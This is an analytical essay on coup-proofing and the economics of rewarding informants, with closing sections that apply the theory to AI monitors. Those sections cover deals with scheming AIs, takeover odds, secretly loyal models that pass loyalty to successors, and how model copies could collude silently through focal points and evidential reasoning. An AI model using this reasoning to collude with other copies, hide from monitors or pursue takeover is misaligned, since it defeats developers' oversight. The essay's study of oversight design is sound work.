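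The comparison might not show a deterrent effect even if one exists, because rulers in the greatest danger have the most reason to counterbalance. Even if their forces deterred some plots, these rulers might still face as many attempts as safer ones. The finding about new forces has the same problem, since a ruler may create a force because he senses that a coup is coming. De Bruin believes that new forces provoke attempts, but she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out this alternative.

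The effect on coup risk seems to depend on the kind of force. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. The result for intelligence services is striking because their main job is to watch. They can find out what officers are saying, but officers dislike this, and the services may have few troops to stop a coup.

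De Bruin's case studies only partly support this. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita created a popular militia in Mali, and the army overthrew him in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana, a fairly safe choice judging by the statistics, but his army overthrew him in 1966.

Once a coup is under way, a presidential guard can help keep the leader from being captured. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* examined coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who already had a presidential guard, and that coups were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader. A leader who stays free can still give orders to anyone willing to fight for him.

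### Why some soldiers resist

Suppose the president in the colonel's story has an army and a separate guard, and the colonel belongs to the army. The guard could protect the president by making the plot harder to arrange. Army officers meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but army and guard commanders rarely meet, so the colonel would have to approach a near stranger. Quinlivan's account of well-trained officers relies on this barrier to coordination.

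The guard could also protect the president by fighting. Its commander knows that a president installed by the army would have little use for it. The new ruler might disband it or put it under army command, because the ousted president could call on it to return him to power. The colonel can promise that the guard will keep its pay and barracks, but the guard commander knows that nothing would force him to keep that promise once he is in power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

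De Bruin compared these explanations across twelve failed and four successful coup attempts. Commitment problems, including the threat of resistance, were much more prominent than coordination problems. Counterbalancing worked mainly because some soldiers had reasons to resist. Expecting to lose out if the ruler fell was reason enough, even for soldiers who did not like him.

Even a small force can seriously weaken a coup by resisting it. Plotters often succeed by announcing that they have already won, and other officers accept this because they do not want to be on the losing side. Shooting at the palace gates shows that the plotters have not yet won, which gives undecided officers a reason to keep waiting.

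However, the sixteen cases are biased toward plots that met resistance, because they leave out plots abandoned for lack of coordination. If a colonel gives up because he can't find a safe way to approach the guard, there is no coup attempt for De Bruin to study. Her conclusion is supported by the statistical finding that counterbalanced rulers did not face fewer attempts, since barriers to coordination should have prevented some. But rulers' choices may distort that finding.

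Some scholars still prefer the other explanation. Mehrl and Choulis (2021), in *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, write that counterbalancing works because rival organisations are separate and cannot coordinate, and that it does not require them to be loyal. De Bruin's account does not require loyalty either, but the two accounts differ on what happens if rivals find a way to communicate. The ruler is then in danger if separation was protecting him, but if the guard's fear of losing its position protects him, he is safe until someone makes the guard a believable offer.

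Informants inside the East German army could have reported a plot but had no troops to stop one. A rival force can do both, and De Bruin's evidence suggests that it protects against coups mainly by stopping plots rather than reporting them.

### Conflicting results, and when rulers dare

Other researchers have measured the effect differently and reached different answers, and *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth, 2016) reviews several of their studies. Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that rulers with large paramilitary forces relative to the army faced fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, but that the number of separate military organisations made no difference. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found in 2015 that attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing, and that counterbalancing did not affect whether attempts succeeded.

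The last result contradicts De Bruin. Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. A count of organisations gives a ceremonial guard the same weight as an armoured division, while Powell's ratio accounts for size and De Bruin's data record command and deployment. Powell's result also fits her mechanism, because a larger force is better able to resist. But his finding of fewer attempts conflicts with hers, and no one has settled the question. Jerg Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, wanted to see how her results on coup success would change with different measures. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

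If new forces provoke coups, the timing is difficult for rulers, because those who most fear their officers have the strongest reason to build a counterweight, but those officers are also best placed to strike first. The literature that Sudduth reviews generally finds that fear of a coup leads rulers to take steps to prevent one. But she notes that soldiers who expect to lose resources may overthrow a ruler to prevent the loss. In a later study of purges in dictatorships, she argued that dictators tend to remove dangerous colleagues when those colleagues are temporarily too weak to organise a coup. On this view, a purge may be a sign that the ruler feels safe enough to act.

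Some rulers avoided the problem because they inherited their counterweights. Mehrl and Choulis note that France had created paramilitary units throughout its colonies, which new governments could use to counterbalance the army after independence. Governments elsewhere often had to create such units despite a strong army that could deter them or stop them by force. Using global data and a comparison of Côte d'Ivoire with Ghana, Mehrl and Choulis found that former French colonies counterbalance more than other countries. An army that has always shared power with a gendarmerie also has less to resent than one that faces a new rival.

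### What it costs

Resistance to a coup can stop it but can also start a civil war. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. She argues that this is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power, which is where a ruler wants them. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but she finds in her book that an armed counterweight makes it more likely. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and another in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

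Coup-proofing may also encourage rebellion far from the capital. Powell (2017) argues that the danger depends on how much the ruler fears a coup, because a frightened ruler will not send his best troops away to fight rebels.

Coup-proofing also weakens the army in war. In the months before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria both received several hundred modern Soviet tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, but Syria gave them to units that protected the regime or waited in reserve, so the divisions that opened its offensive fought with older tanks. Iraq's chief of staff later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Böhmelt and Pilster's study of battles between 1965 and 1999, which Sudduth summarises, found a similar pattern. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for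 each defender killed.

Greitens argues that organising security services to prevent coups leads to more violence against civilians. In her account, a ruler cannot protect himself fully against both coups and popular unrest, because the first requires several competing services staffed by a trusted group, and the second requires one coordinated service whose members come from the whole population and understand it. Competing services collect poorer information about the public, because each has only part of the information and its officers come from a narrow group. They cannot identify the few organisers of a protest in advance, so they use violence against many people. Competition between services and social distance from the victims also give officers reasons to escalate.

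Greitens classes East Germany's security system as unified. Counting informants, it had one member for every 67 people, while Iraq's had one for every 5,090. The Stasi knew enough about people to ruin their lives quietly. Saddam's agencies knew less about most Iraqis and killed far more people than the Stasi did.

Chile's military regime used several competing agencies until 1977 and a single coordinated one afterwards, and state violence fell over the life of the regime. This fits the argument that divided services lead to more violence, but new dictatorships are often most violent while they are destroying the opposition, so violence might have fallen anyway. In the Philippines, where Ferdinand Marcos kept his services divided, violence increased over time.

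### When the rival joins the plot

A counterweight is itself an armed force close to the ruler, and sometimes it attempts a coup. Mehrl and Choulis mention Burkina Faso, where the presidential guard attempted one in 2015. They also mention that gendarmes in Niger arrested officers in 2010 for plotting a coup, and that gendarmes in Gabon stopped an attempt in early 2019. In 2023, however, Niger's presidential guard detained the president, and the army command accepted it. A month later, the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard took power in a coup.

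Sudan is an example of a counterweight and the army acting together against the ruler. Omar al-Bashir took power in a coup in 1989 and had good reason to expect another. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from militias that had fought for it in Darfur, under the command of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The RSF first operated under the intelligence service and later answered to Bashir himself, who wanted protection from both the army and the intelligence service. It seemed likely to fight for him because it had its own recruits, mostly from Darfur, and its own sources of money, including gold.

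Mass protests began in December 2018, and in April 2019 crowds camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum. Bashir's forces would probably have had to kill large numbers of people to save him, and some soldiers had already begun to protect the protesters. The army removed him on 11 April. The RSF did not resist, and Hemedti became deputy head of the new military council under the army general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan.

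De Bruin's mechanism helps explain why the counterweight failed. A guard resists when it expects to lose from a coup. Hemedti could expect to gain from this one, and he had less need to trust the generals' promises than a weaker commander would have had, because he kept his troops and could fight if the generals broke their word. The RSF's independence, which was supposed to make it useful to Bashir, also made it a good partner for the army. The seat on the council worked much like a side payment, though it secured Hemedti's participation as well as his silence.

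The army and the RSF shared an interest in removing Bashir and later in keeping civilians from controlling them, and in October 2021 they overthrew the civilian part of the government together. But each still feared the other. A political agreement of December 2022 called for the RSF to be merged into the army, which would have ended Hemedti's independence. The army wanted the merger done within about two years, the RSF wanted ten, and on 15 April 2023 they went to war.

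A ruler who relies on rivalry is therefore betting that his subordinates will distrust each other when he needs them to. Sudan's commanders distrusted each other before and after the coup, but this didn't stop them from acting together during the few days in which they decided Bashir's future. If Hemedti had expected in 2019 that the army would soon try to absorb his force, he might have fought for Bashir.

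## When does rewarding one subordinate for reporting another work?

Hemedti let Bashir fall because he could expect to gain from the coup. Any ruler who depends on his subordinates' reports faces the same risk, since plotters can reward silence just as he can reward reporting. Economists have worked out how much the ruler must offer, and what other conditions must hold for the offer to work.

### Outbidding the side payment

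The standard model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986). It has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent knows something the principal does not, such as how easy the job is, so he can work slowly and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the truth, which he can hide but not forge. Tirole's central point was that members of an organisation form coalitions, which can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information that passes up the hierarchy.

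The agent will pay the supervisor to hide the proof as long as this costs him less than exposure would. To prevent that, the principal's reward for reporting must exceed the largest side payment the agent can deliver. The supervisor usually receives less than the agent is willing to spend, because disguising cash uses up some of its value and a favour is often worth less to the supervisor than what the agent gives up to provide it.

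Suppose a quartermaster gains 100 by selling his regiment's fuel, and 20 per cent of any secret payment is lost on the way. An auditor has found the receipts, and the president offers him 50 for reporting the sale. The quartermaster can match this by spending 62.5, of which the auditor receives 50. He spends slightly more so that the auditor prefers to stay silent, and keeps almost 37.5. The most the quartermaster could spend is 100, of which the auditor would receive 80, so the president has to offer more than 80 for the auditor to report.

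Suppose two auditors each have a copy of the receipts, and each would get 50 for reporting. One report is enough to expose the quartermaster, so he has to pay both auditors to stay silent, which costs 125. He gains only 100 from the fuel, so collusion fails. In general, if the wrongdoer gains *G*, a share *k* of any bribe reaches its recipient, and *n* supervisors hold proof, collusion fails when the reward *R* offered to each supervisor exceeds *kG*/*n*. In this example, the reward must exceed 40 with two auditors and 20 with four.

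Rewarding one subordinate for reporting another only works if each auditor has his own proof. If the second auditor has to get the receipts from the first, the quartermaster only needs to bribe the first.

Harsher punishment does not solve the problem by itself, because it also raises the bribe a wrongdoer will offer, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. If exposure means that the quartermaster loses his 100 and serves a prison term he minds as much as losing another 60, he will pay up to 160 for silence. The president then has to offer a lone auditor more than 128. A colonel who faces execution for plotting a coup would presumably offer everything he has as a bribe.

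### Two auditors who can expose each other

If no money is lost when the quartermaster bribes a lone auditor, the president has to offer the auditor the quartermaster's whole gain. The president recovers 100 and pays out 100, so he is no better off. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, looked for a cheaper arrangement using a second, equally corruptible auditor.

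In their model, both auditors see what the agent did, have proof of it, and report at the same time. If their reports agree, neither gets anything beyond his wage. If one reports the truth and the other covers it up, the honest auditor receives a reward *R*, while the other keeps his bribe *B* but suffers a punishment *P*. The payoffs are as follows, with the first auditor's listed first.

| | Second auditor reports | Second auditor covers up |
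|---|---|---|
| First auditor reports | 0, 0 | *R*, *B* − *P* |
| First auditor covers up | *B* − *P*, *R* | *B*, *B* |

The quartermaster has 100 to divide, so he can offer each auditor at most 50. Suppose the reward and the punishment are both 60. If an auditor expects his colleague to report, he gets 0 by reporting too and −10 by covering up. If he expects his colleague to cover up, he gets 60 by reporting and 50 by covering up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each auditor does better by reporting in both cases, although both would be richer if both took the money.

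The president gets the truth and never has to pay the 60, because the reward goes only to an auditor who exposes a colleague's lie. But he must pay a second auditor's wages, and Kofman and Lawarrée suspected this cost was why such schemes are not more common.

The president could save money by sending the second auditor only some of the time, but no punishment is harsh enough to make up for the missing audits. Suppose he sends a second auditor in half the cases where the first finds nothing, offers a reward of 90, and never tells an auditor whether he is first or second. If the auditors expect each other to take bribes, neither expects to be punished, so the punishment does not deter them. Each thinks he has a one in three chance of being second and able to earn the reward by exposing his colleague, so he will accept any bribe above 30, and the quartermaster can afford to pay each of them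 nearly 67.

Always telling the second auditor that he is second does not help either. He will demand a bribe of 90, but the first auditor will settle for almost nothing because he knows the second will take a bribe, so the quartermaster can still afford to bribe both.

In Kofman and Lawarrée's solution, the president only sometimes tells the second auditor that he is second, and the quartermaster never learns whether the auditor was told. An auditor who knows he is second also knows that the first one lied, so he can collect 90 by reporting. The quartermaster has already paid the first auditor and can't afford to outbid that. If the president informs the second auditor half the time, the first auditor faces a one in four chance that an informed colleague will expose him. With these numbers, their formulas show that bribery stops paying once the punishment exceeds 210.

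The auditors must not be able to talk to each other, or they could agree to stay silent. The Stasi's practice of hiding informants' identities from one another helped prevent this, though it failed with Schedlinski and Anderson.

### Planted lapses

An auditor may also find nothing because he didn't look, either out of laziness or because the agent paid him in advance not to watch. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this second possibility to Tirole's model. A reward for handing over proof is little use if the auditor hasn't gathered any.

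Rahman illustrates the problem with Ann, who owns a restaurant and has Bob check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him for finding none, he will report that everything is fine. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

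Rahman also works out the payments for a monitor who watches a worker, where watching takes effort that the monitor values at 1. Suppose the principal secretly tells the worker to be idle one time in ten. The principal then pays the monitor 10 for correctly reporting idleness and about 1.11 for correctly reporting work. A monitor who watches earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. A monitor who always gives the same answer without looking also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher payments make watching the better choice. The payment for correctly reporting idleness must grow as idleness becomes rarer, reaching 100 if the worker is told to be idle one time in a hundred.

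Organisations already use similar tests. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on the screens of its baggage inspectors. Police investigators in the United States have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. Planted lapses waste working time, since the worker in Rahman's example does nothing while he pretends that being idle is his own choice. Rahman suggests that a harmless signal, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks, could serve instead.

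Rahman acknowledges that the basic contract does not prevent collusion. If the worker tells the monitor about his secret instructions, the monitor can collect his pay without watching. A monitor who can distinguish planted lapses from real ones can likewise pass every test and still ignore real wrongdoing.

### Paying the first conspirator to confess

A government can also offer the reward to the conspirators themselves. Competition authorities do this with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Under a leniency programme, a firm that confesses and gives evidence against the others escapes some or all of its punishment. The United States gives immunity to the first firm in a cartel to come forward with evidence. Rahman compares this to the leniency police investigators have offered corrupt officers for reporting on their colleagues.

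Cartel members racing to report first face something like the auditors' dilemma. In *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, Sauvagnat (2010) shows that an authority can exploit this dilemma even without evidence. If only the authority knows how strong its case is, it can open an investigation that it expects to find nothing, and firms may still confess. In his model, the authority does best by granting amnesty only if exactly one member reports.

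Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested whether leniency works in practice. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he built a model of how cartels form and end and applied it to every American cartel case brought over twenty years.

When leniency is introduced, a jump in the number of cartels discovered suggests better detection, and a later fall below the old level suggests deterrence. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 hidden cartels, ten new ones form each year, and the authority finds 10 per cent of those that exist each year. It finds ten a year, and the total stays at 100. If leniency doubles the rate of detection, the authority finds twenty in the first year. The number of cartels then shrinks, and discoveries gradually return to ten a year. But if leniency also halves the number of new cartels, discoveries eventually fall to five a year.

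Miller's tests were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. This evidence is useful because deterrence is normally hard to measure, but firms getting better at hiding could also explain some of the later fall in cartel discoveries. Laboratory experiments, in which researchers can see every cartel, support the same conclusion. Participants formed fewer cartels and reported more of them when there was a leniency rule. The evidence from Europe is less encouraging. The European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, did not clearly make collusion harder.

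According to the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023), leniency applications in its members' jurisdictions fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021. Fewer cartels may have formed, or firms may have decided that confessing was no longer in their interest. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that authorities can win many convictions through these programmes while weakening deterrence, because firms that expect reduced punishment have less to fear from joining a cartel.

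### How rewards go wrong

Kofman and Lawarrée's auditors work together only once. Auditors who expect to work together again have more reason to stay silent. Suppose the quartermaster pays each of them 40 every year, and the reward for exposing the other is 60. An auditor who reports gets 60 now but no more bribes. If the arrangement has a probability *d* of continuing each year, staying silent is worth an expected total of 40/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 60 whenever *d* is greater than one third. A reward that easily breaks up a one-time conspiracy can therefore fail against colleagues who expect to keep their jobs. To make repeated collusion harder, the principal can rotate the auditors or draw them from a large pool, much as Saddam moved his officers from post to post.

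Rewards can also hold a conspiracy together. *Strategic leniency* (2020), which examines 42 European Commission cases, discusses the possibility that cartel members use leniency to punish a firm that breaks their agreement. This would give each member a reason to keep to the agreed price, since the others could report any firm that did not.

The same work considers false reports made in the hope that the authority will fine a rival. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid this problem by assuming that an auditor cannot falsify proof without the agent's help. An informant who reports a conversation usually has no proof beyond his word. Suppose the reward is 60 and the president believes one false accusation in four. An invented plot then brings the informant 15 on average, so he will be tempted to invent one unless the expected punishment for lying exceeds 15. But a president who punishes every report he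 cannot confirm will also punish honest informants who lack proof, and they will stop reporting to him.

Very large rewards give subordinates another way to collude. If the president offers 150 for exposing a fraud that costs the guilty man only 100, an auditor and a quartermaster can stage one together. The auditor collects 150 and pays the quartermaster 125, of which 100 arrives after the usual loss. This covers the quartermaster's penalty and leaves the auditor with 25. The reward therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

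The principal's promise may also be worthless. Once the auditor has handed over the receipts, the president can save money by not paying him. Rahman similarly argues that a monitor who owned the business would refuse to confirm that his employee had worked, because he would have to pay the wages himself. The wrongdoer's promise is also hard to trust, since no court will enforce a bribe. But Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the wrongdoer can bind himself to pay, and among old comrades this may be realistic. An informant can reasonably prefer a friend's promise of 40 to a promise of 60 from a president who has cheated informants before.

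Rewarding one subordinate for reporting another should therefore work when:

1. The watcher looks, recognises wrongdoing and obtains evidence that the principal can check.
2. His reward exceeds the largest side payment the wrongdoer can deliver to him, given how many other watchers the wrongdoer must silence.
3. The reward is not large enough to make staging an offence worthwhile, and a false accusation costs the watcher more than it is likely to bring him.
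4. Watchers cannot agree among themselves to stay silent, and do not deal with the same people for long enough to trust them.
5. The watcher believes that the principal will pay him and protect him from retaliation.
6. Above all, the watcher values his own reward more than the plot's success.

The earlier calculations no longer hold if the watcher wants the plot to succeed. Suppose the guard commander values a successful coup at 1,000, and his report would cut its chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent. Silence is then worth 500 to him even without a bribe, so a reward of 80 is too small to make him report. A second watcher with the same hopes would not help, because the colonel doesn't need to pay him either. The Stasi could get reports from its convinced informants without paying much because they sided with the state.

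### Could a developer pay an AI to inform?

Unlike a president, a developer can train an AI monitor to report. The developer can plant violations, compare the monitor's reports with what it planted, and adjust the model. This resembles Rahman's contract, except that the developer changes the monitor instead of paying it. Paying for loyalty matters only if training has failed and left the model with hidden aims of its own.

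Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) considers deals with schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against their developers. The post opens with a scenario set in March 2028, in which a company has automated its software engineering and is preparing a stronger model. Its safety team does not know whether the current model or early versions of the next one are scheming. The post argues that a deal with an early schemer could help prevent more dangerous models from attempting a takeover later.

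Shlegeris, posting as Buck (2025), argued in *Linkpost* that an AI that could take over would probably refuse payment for revealing itself. An early scheming AI is too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over, so it may have no better option than a deal.

This is the sixth condition in another form. Suppose a model values a successful takeover at 100 and the developer's offer at 5, and thinks the developer is 60 per cent likely to pay. Accepting is then worth 3 to the model. If it has a 2 per cent chance of taking over, scheming is worth 2, so it should accept. If its chance is 20 per cent, scheming is worth 20, and the developer would have to offer something the model values at more than 33. An offer that persuades a weak model can therefore fail to persuade its stronger successor.

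The size of the reward needed also depends on the AI's preferences. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that some schemers could be bought off with a very small fraction of all future resources. This applies to an AI that values each additional resource less than the last, since a tiny share might give it most of what it could ever want. An AI that values twice the resources twice as much would demand a share at least as large as its chance of taking everything.

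A developer could also offer a smaller, earlier reward, such as computing time or a donation to a cause the model chooses. The comment suggests giving some reward for an admission of misalignment and a larger one for compelling evidence, because an admission alone would not convince sceptics. It would not convince a careful principal either, since a model might confess because developers have rewarded confessions, just as Bob would report mismatches he had never looked for.

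A model with something to confess has good reasons to doubt the offer. It probably cannot sue the company, which can retrain or delete it once it confesses. It may also be unable to check that the offer is real, because the company controls almost everything it sees. A company that regularly stages violations to test its monitors gives them further reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test.

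Even considering the offer could be dangerous for the model if the developer reads its reasoning. One suggestion, from the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is to let the model consider the deal in a space it can verify is private. That might make an honest answer more likely, but it would also give a schemer somewhere to plan unobserved.

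*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* builds on the Redwood post and on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. To get around some of this distrust, it proposes that developers first look for deals that they can complete soon and that the AI can verify, rather than try to make long-term promises believable. This would help with the fifth condition, provided the model wants something the developer can deliver quickly. A model that mainly wants influence over the distant future may still have to rely on a promise.

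Reporting another AI is a different decision from confessing because it depends on how the two AIs' goals relate. If their goals conflict, the monitor may lose nothing by exposing the other, and even a modest reward could be enough. If they are copies that share a goal, the monitor wants the other to succeed, so the developer must offer a reward that the monitor values more than that goal, even if the other AI has given it nothing to stay silent.

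## Can copies of one AI model coordinate without communicating?

Copies of one model could protect each other without a bribe or a conversation in two ways. They might share a goal, so that each gains when another succeeds. Or each might expect the other to choose as it does, and stay silent because it expects silence in return. Either condition can hold without the other. Two brothers who each want the throne may think very much alike and still gladly report each other's plots. Strangers who both want the king dead will not inform on each other, even if they cannot guess each other's next move.

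### Do copies want the same thing?

Training gives every copy of a model the same dispositions, but the same disposition can lead two copies to pursue different things. Copies share a goal when they all pursue the same outcome, whichever copy brings it about. Suppose training leaves a model with a hidden goal of seeing a certain company dominate its market. A monitor that sees another copy rigging a contract for that company needs no side payment to stay silent, because the misconduct itself advances the monitor's goal.

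Now suppose training leaves the model wanting a high score on whatever task it is doing. The goal can again be worded the same way for every copy, but a copy that is coding wants a high score for its own coding, and a copy that is monitoring wants a high score for its own monitoring. If the developer raises the monitor's score for each violation it finds, the two copies are rivals. Philosophers call such preferences indexical because, like the word "I", they refer to something different depending on who has them. This section calls them self-regarding. Rewards work on self-regarding copies under much the same conditions as they do on auditors.

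A wish to survive could lead a copy either to report other copies or to protect them. If a copy wants its own run to continue, it may be happy to see another copy shut down. If it wants the trained model to continue, all copies share that goal, and reporting any one of them endangers the model, because the developer may respond by retraining or withdrawing it. Unlike an East German army informant who denounced a fellow officer, a copy that reports another copy's hidden aims also comes close to confessing, because the developer will immediately suspect it of having the same aims.

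Nobody can yet tell with confidence what goals, if any, a model has beyond its instructions. There is some reason to expect that copies would share any long-term goals. Many copies run for only minutes or hours, so a long-term goal is more likely to concern the world or the model as a whole than the copy's own future. Training on scores, however, makes it more likely that a monitor will try to do well at its current task and have no goal concerning what happens to the agent.

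An insider could also deliberately give the copies a shared goal. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how an AI system with a secret loyalty could appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. They think this would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, though it could be a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary. They distinguish secret loyalty from a planted trigger, which makes a model misbehave in a fixed way on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would serve the insider flexibly, including in situations the insider never foresaw.

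The colonel had to sound out his fellow officers one by one, and any of them could have reported him to the president. An insider who trains a loyalty into a model only has to do it once, because every copy will then have that loyalty. The insider doesn't need to recruit the copies individually, so there is no recruitment attempt for them to report.

In April 2025 the three judged that an insider would find it very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed. It took a lot of technical work, and researchers at the time could train only basic, easily discovered deception into models. The three expect it to become easier as companies hand AI research over to AI systems, because an executive could have those systems do the work with few people watching. They leave open whether detection will keep up.

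Once one generation of AI systems is secretly loyal, it can be told to make the next one loyal too. Forethought expects this to be much easier than inserting the first secret loyalty, which other models might detect and oppose. AI systems that watch each other could therefore help at first but be useless once the loyal systems run development themselves. By then, the loyal systems could be versions of one model with further training for different jobs, or separately built models that the same loyal AI researchers designed, rather than exact copies. Replacing a company's monitor with a new model would not help if a secretly loyal model had designed the replacement.

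### Finding the same answer separately

Copies that share a goal may still have to act together to achieve it, for example by all choosing the same file to hide an instruction in. If they cannot exchange messages, each has to guess what the others will choose.

People are surprisingly good at coordinating without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling tested this on an informal sample in the 1950s and described the results in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, and told them they would win only if an unseen partner named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, so two of them picked at random would have matched about three times in four. When he asked for any positive number, about two in five wrote 1. He also asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place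 or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

Schelling called such answers focal points. A focal point has to stand out in a way that each person expects the other to notice, but it doesn't have to be the best option in any other respect. Grand Central was the obvious meeting place for people who arrived from New Haven by train, but a sailor might not have thought of it.

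Focal points can also work when the players' interests partly conflict. In another version, if both players named heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both named tails, the amounts were reversed. If their answers differed, neither got anything. Of the 22 people who would get more from heads, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 who would get more from tails. Most of the second group therefore chose the side that paid them a dollar less, for a better chance of getting something.

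Copies of one model have much more in common with each other than Schelling's respondents did. Each copy can use its own choice to predict the other's, since the two will probably be the same. If two copies receive exactly the same input and the developer has switched off the randomness in how they choose words, they should give the same answer whether they intend to or not. Developers usually leave some randomness on, and copies at work rarely receive the same input, so their answers don't always match. A copy trying to match another can allow for this by choosing the option that stands out most, as Schelling's respondents did.

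### A prisoner's dilemma against yourself

Copies that care only about their own payoffs have a harder problem, because each may gain by betraying the other. Suppose two copies have both broken a rule, and the developer questions them separately. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both inform on each other, each gets 1. If only one informs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Second copy stays silent | Second copy informs |
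|---|---|---|
| First copy stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First copy informs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one the two auditors faced. Each copy does better by informing, whatever the other does, so the usual analysis predicts that both will inform.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disputed this in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if two players are equally rational and face the same situation, they will reason to the same conclusion. A player who understands this can ignore the cases where they choose differently and only has to compare 3 with 1. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and expect each other to do the same.

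Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to twenty friends, many of them scientists. Each had to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a separate game with each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Hofstadter was disappointed, but the answers show that clever people do not all reason to the same conclusion, and a player who expects disagreement has no reason to be superrational. Two copies of one model have better grounds for expecting agreement.

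Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected this dilemma with a puzzle about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a person sees a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million or nothing. He may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that he would leave the thousand. People who leave the thousand therefore usually get a million, but their choice cannot change what is already in the box.

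Lewis rewrote the prisoner's dilemma with the same prizes as Newcomb's problem. Each of two separated prisoners can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Neither prisoner can affect whether he gets the million himself. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction instead of the other prisoner's choice.

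He then argued that this difference is superficial. The prediction could come before, during or after the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. One way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of him in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-by-atom duplicate or, as Lewis suggested, a pattern of bits in a computer. The other prisoner is a rough replica that happens to be available, and a copy of an AI model is a much better one.

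Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the two problems are the same. Other philosophers have objected that a prisoner who is certain his partner will do as he does no longer regards being betrayed as possible, and so isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because either way, copies that treat the mixed outcomes as impossible will choose between 3 and 1 and stay silent.

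### When silence is the better choice

Copies that are similar but not identical have to weigh the chance that they will choose differently. Suppose a copy believes that, whichever option it chooses, the other will choose the same with probability *p*. If it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3*p* from silence, because it gets 3 when they match and 0 when they don't. It expects *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, from informing. Silence is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At a 90 per cent chance of matching, silence is worth 2.7 and informing 1.4. At 60 per cent, silence is worth 1.8 and informing 2.6.

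Philosophers call this way of reasoning evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent counts only what its choice causes. The other copy stays silent with probability *q*, and this copy's choice can't change that. Silence is then worth 3*q*, and informing is worth 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Informing is always better by 1 + *q*, so a causal reasoner informs even if it is certain that its copy will do the same and that both will get 1.

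Lewis's own threshold is much lower. With a thousand and a million at stake, an evidential reasoner should leave the thousand if the replica is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, because the thousand is so small compared with the million. The developer sets the stakes when it questions two copies, so it can raise the threshold.

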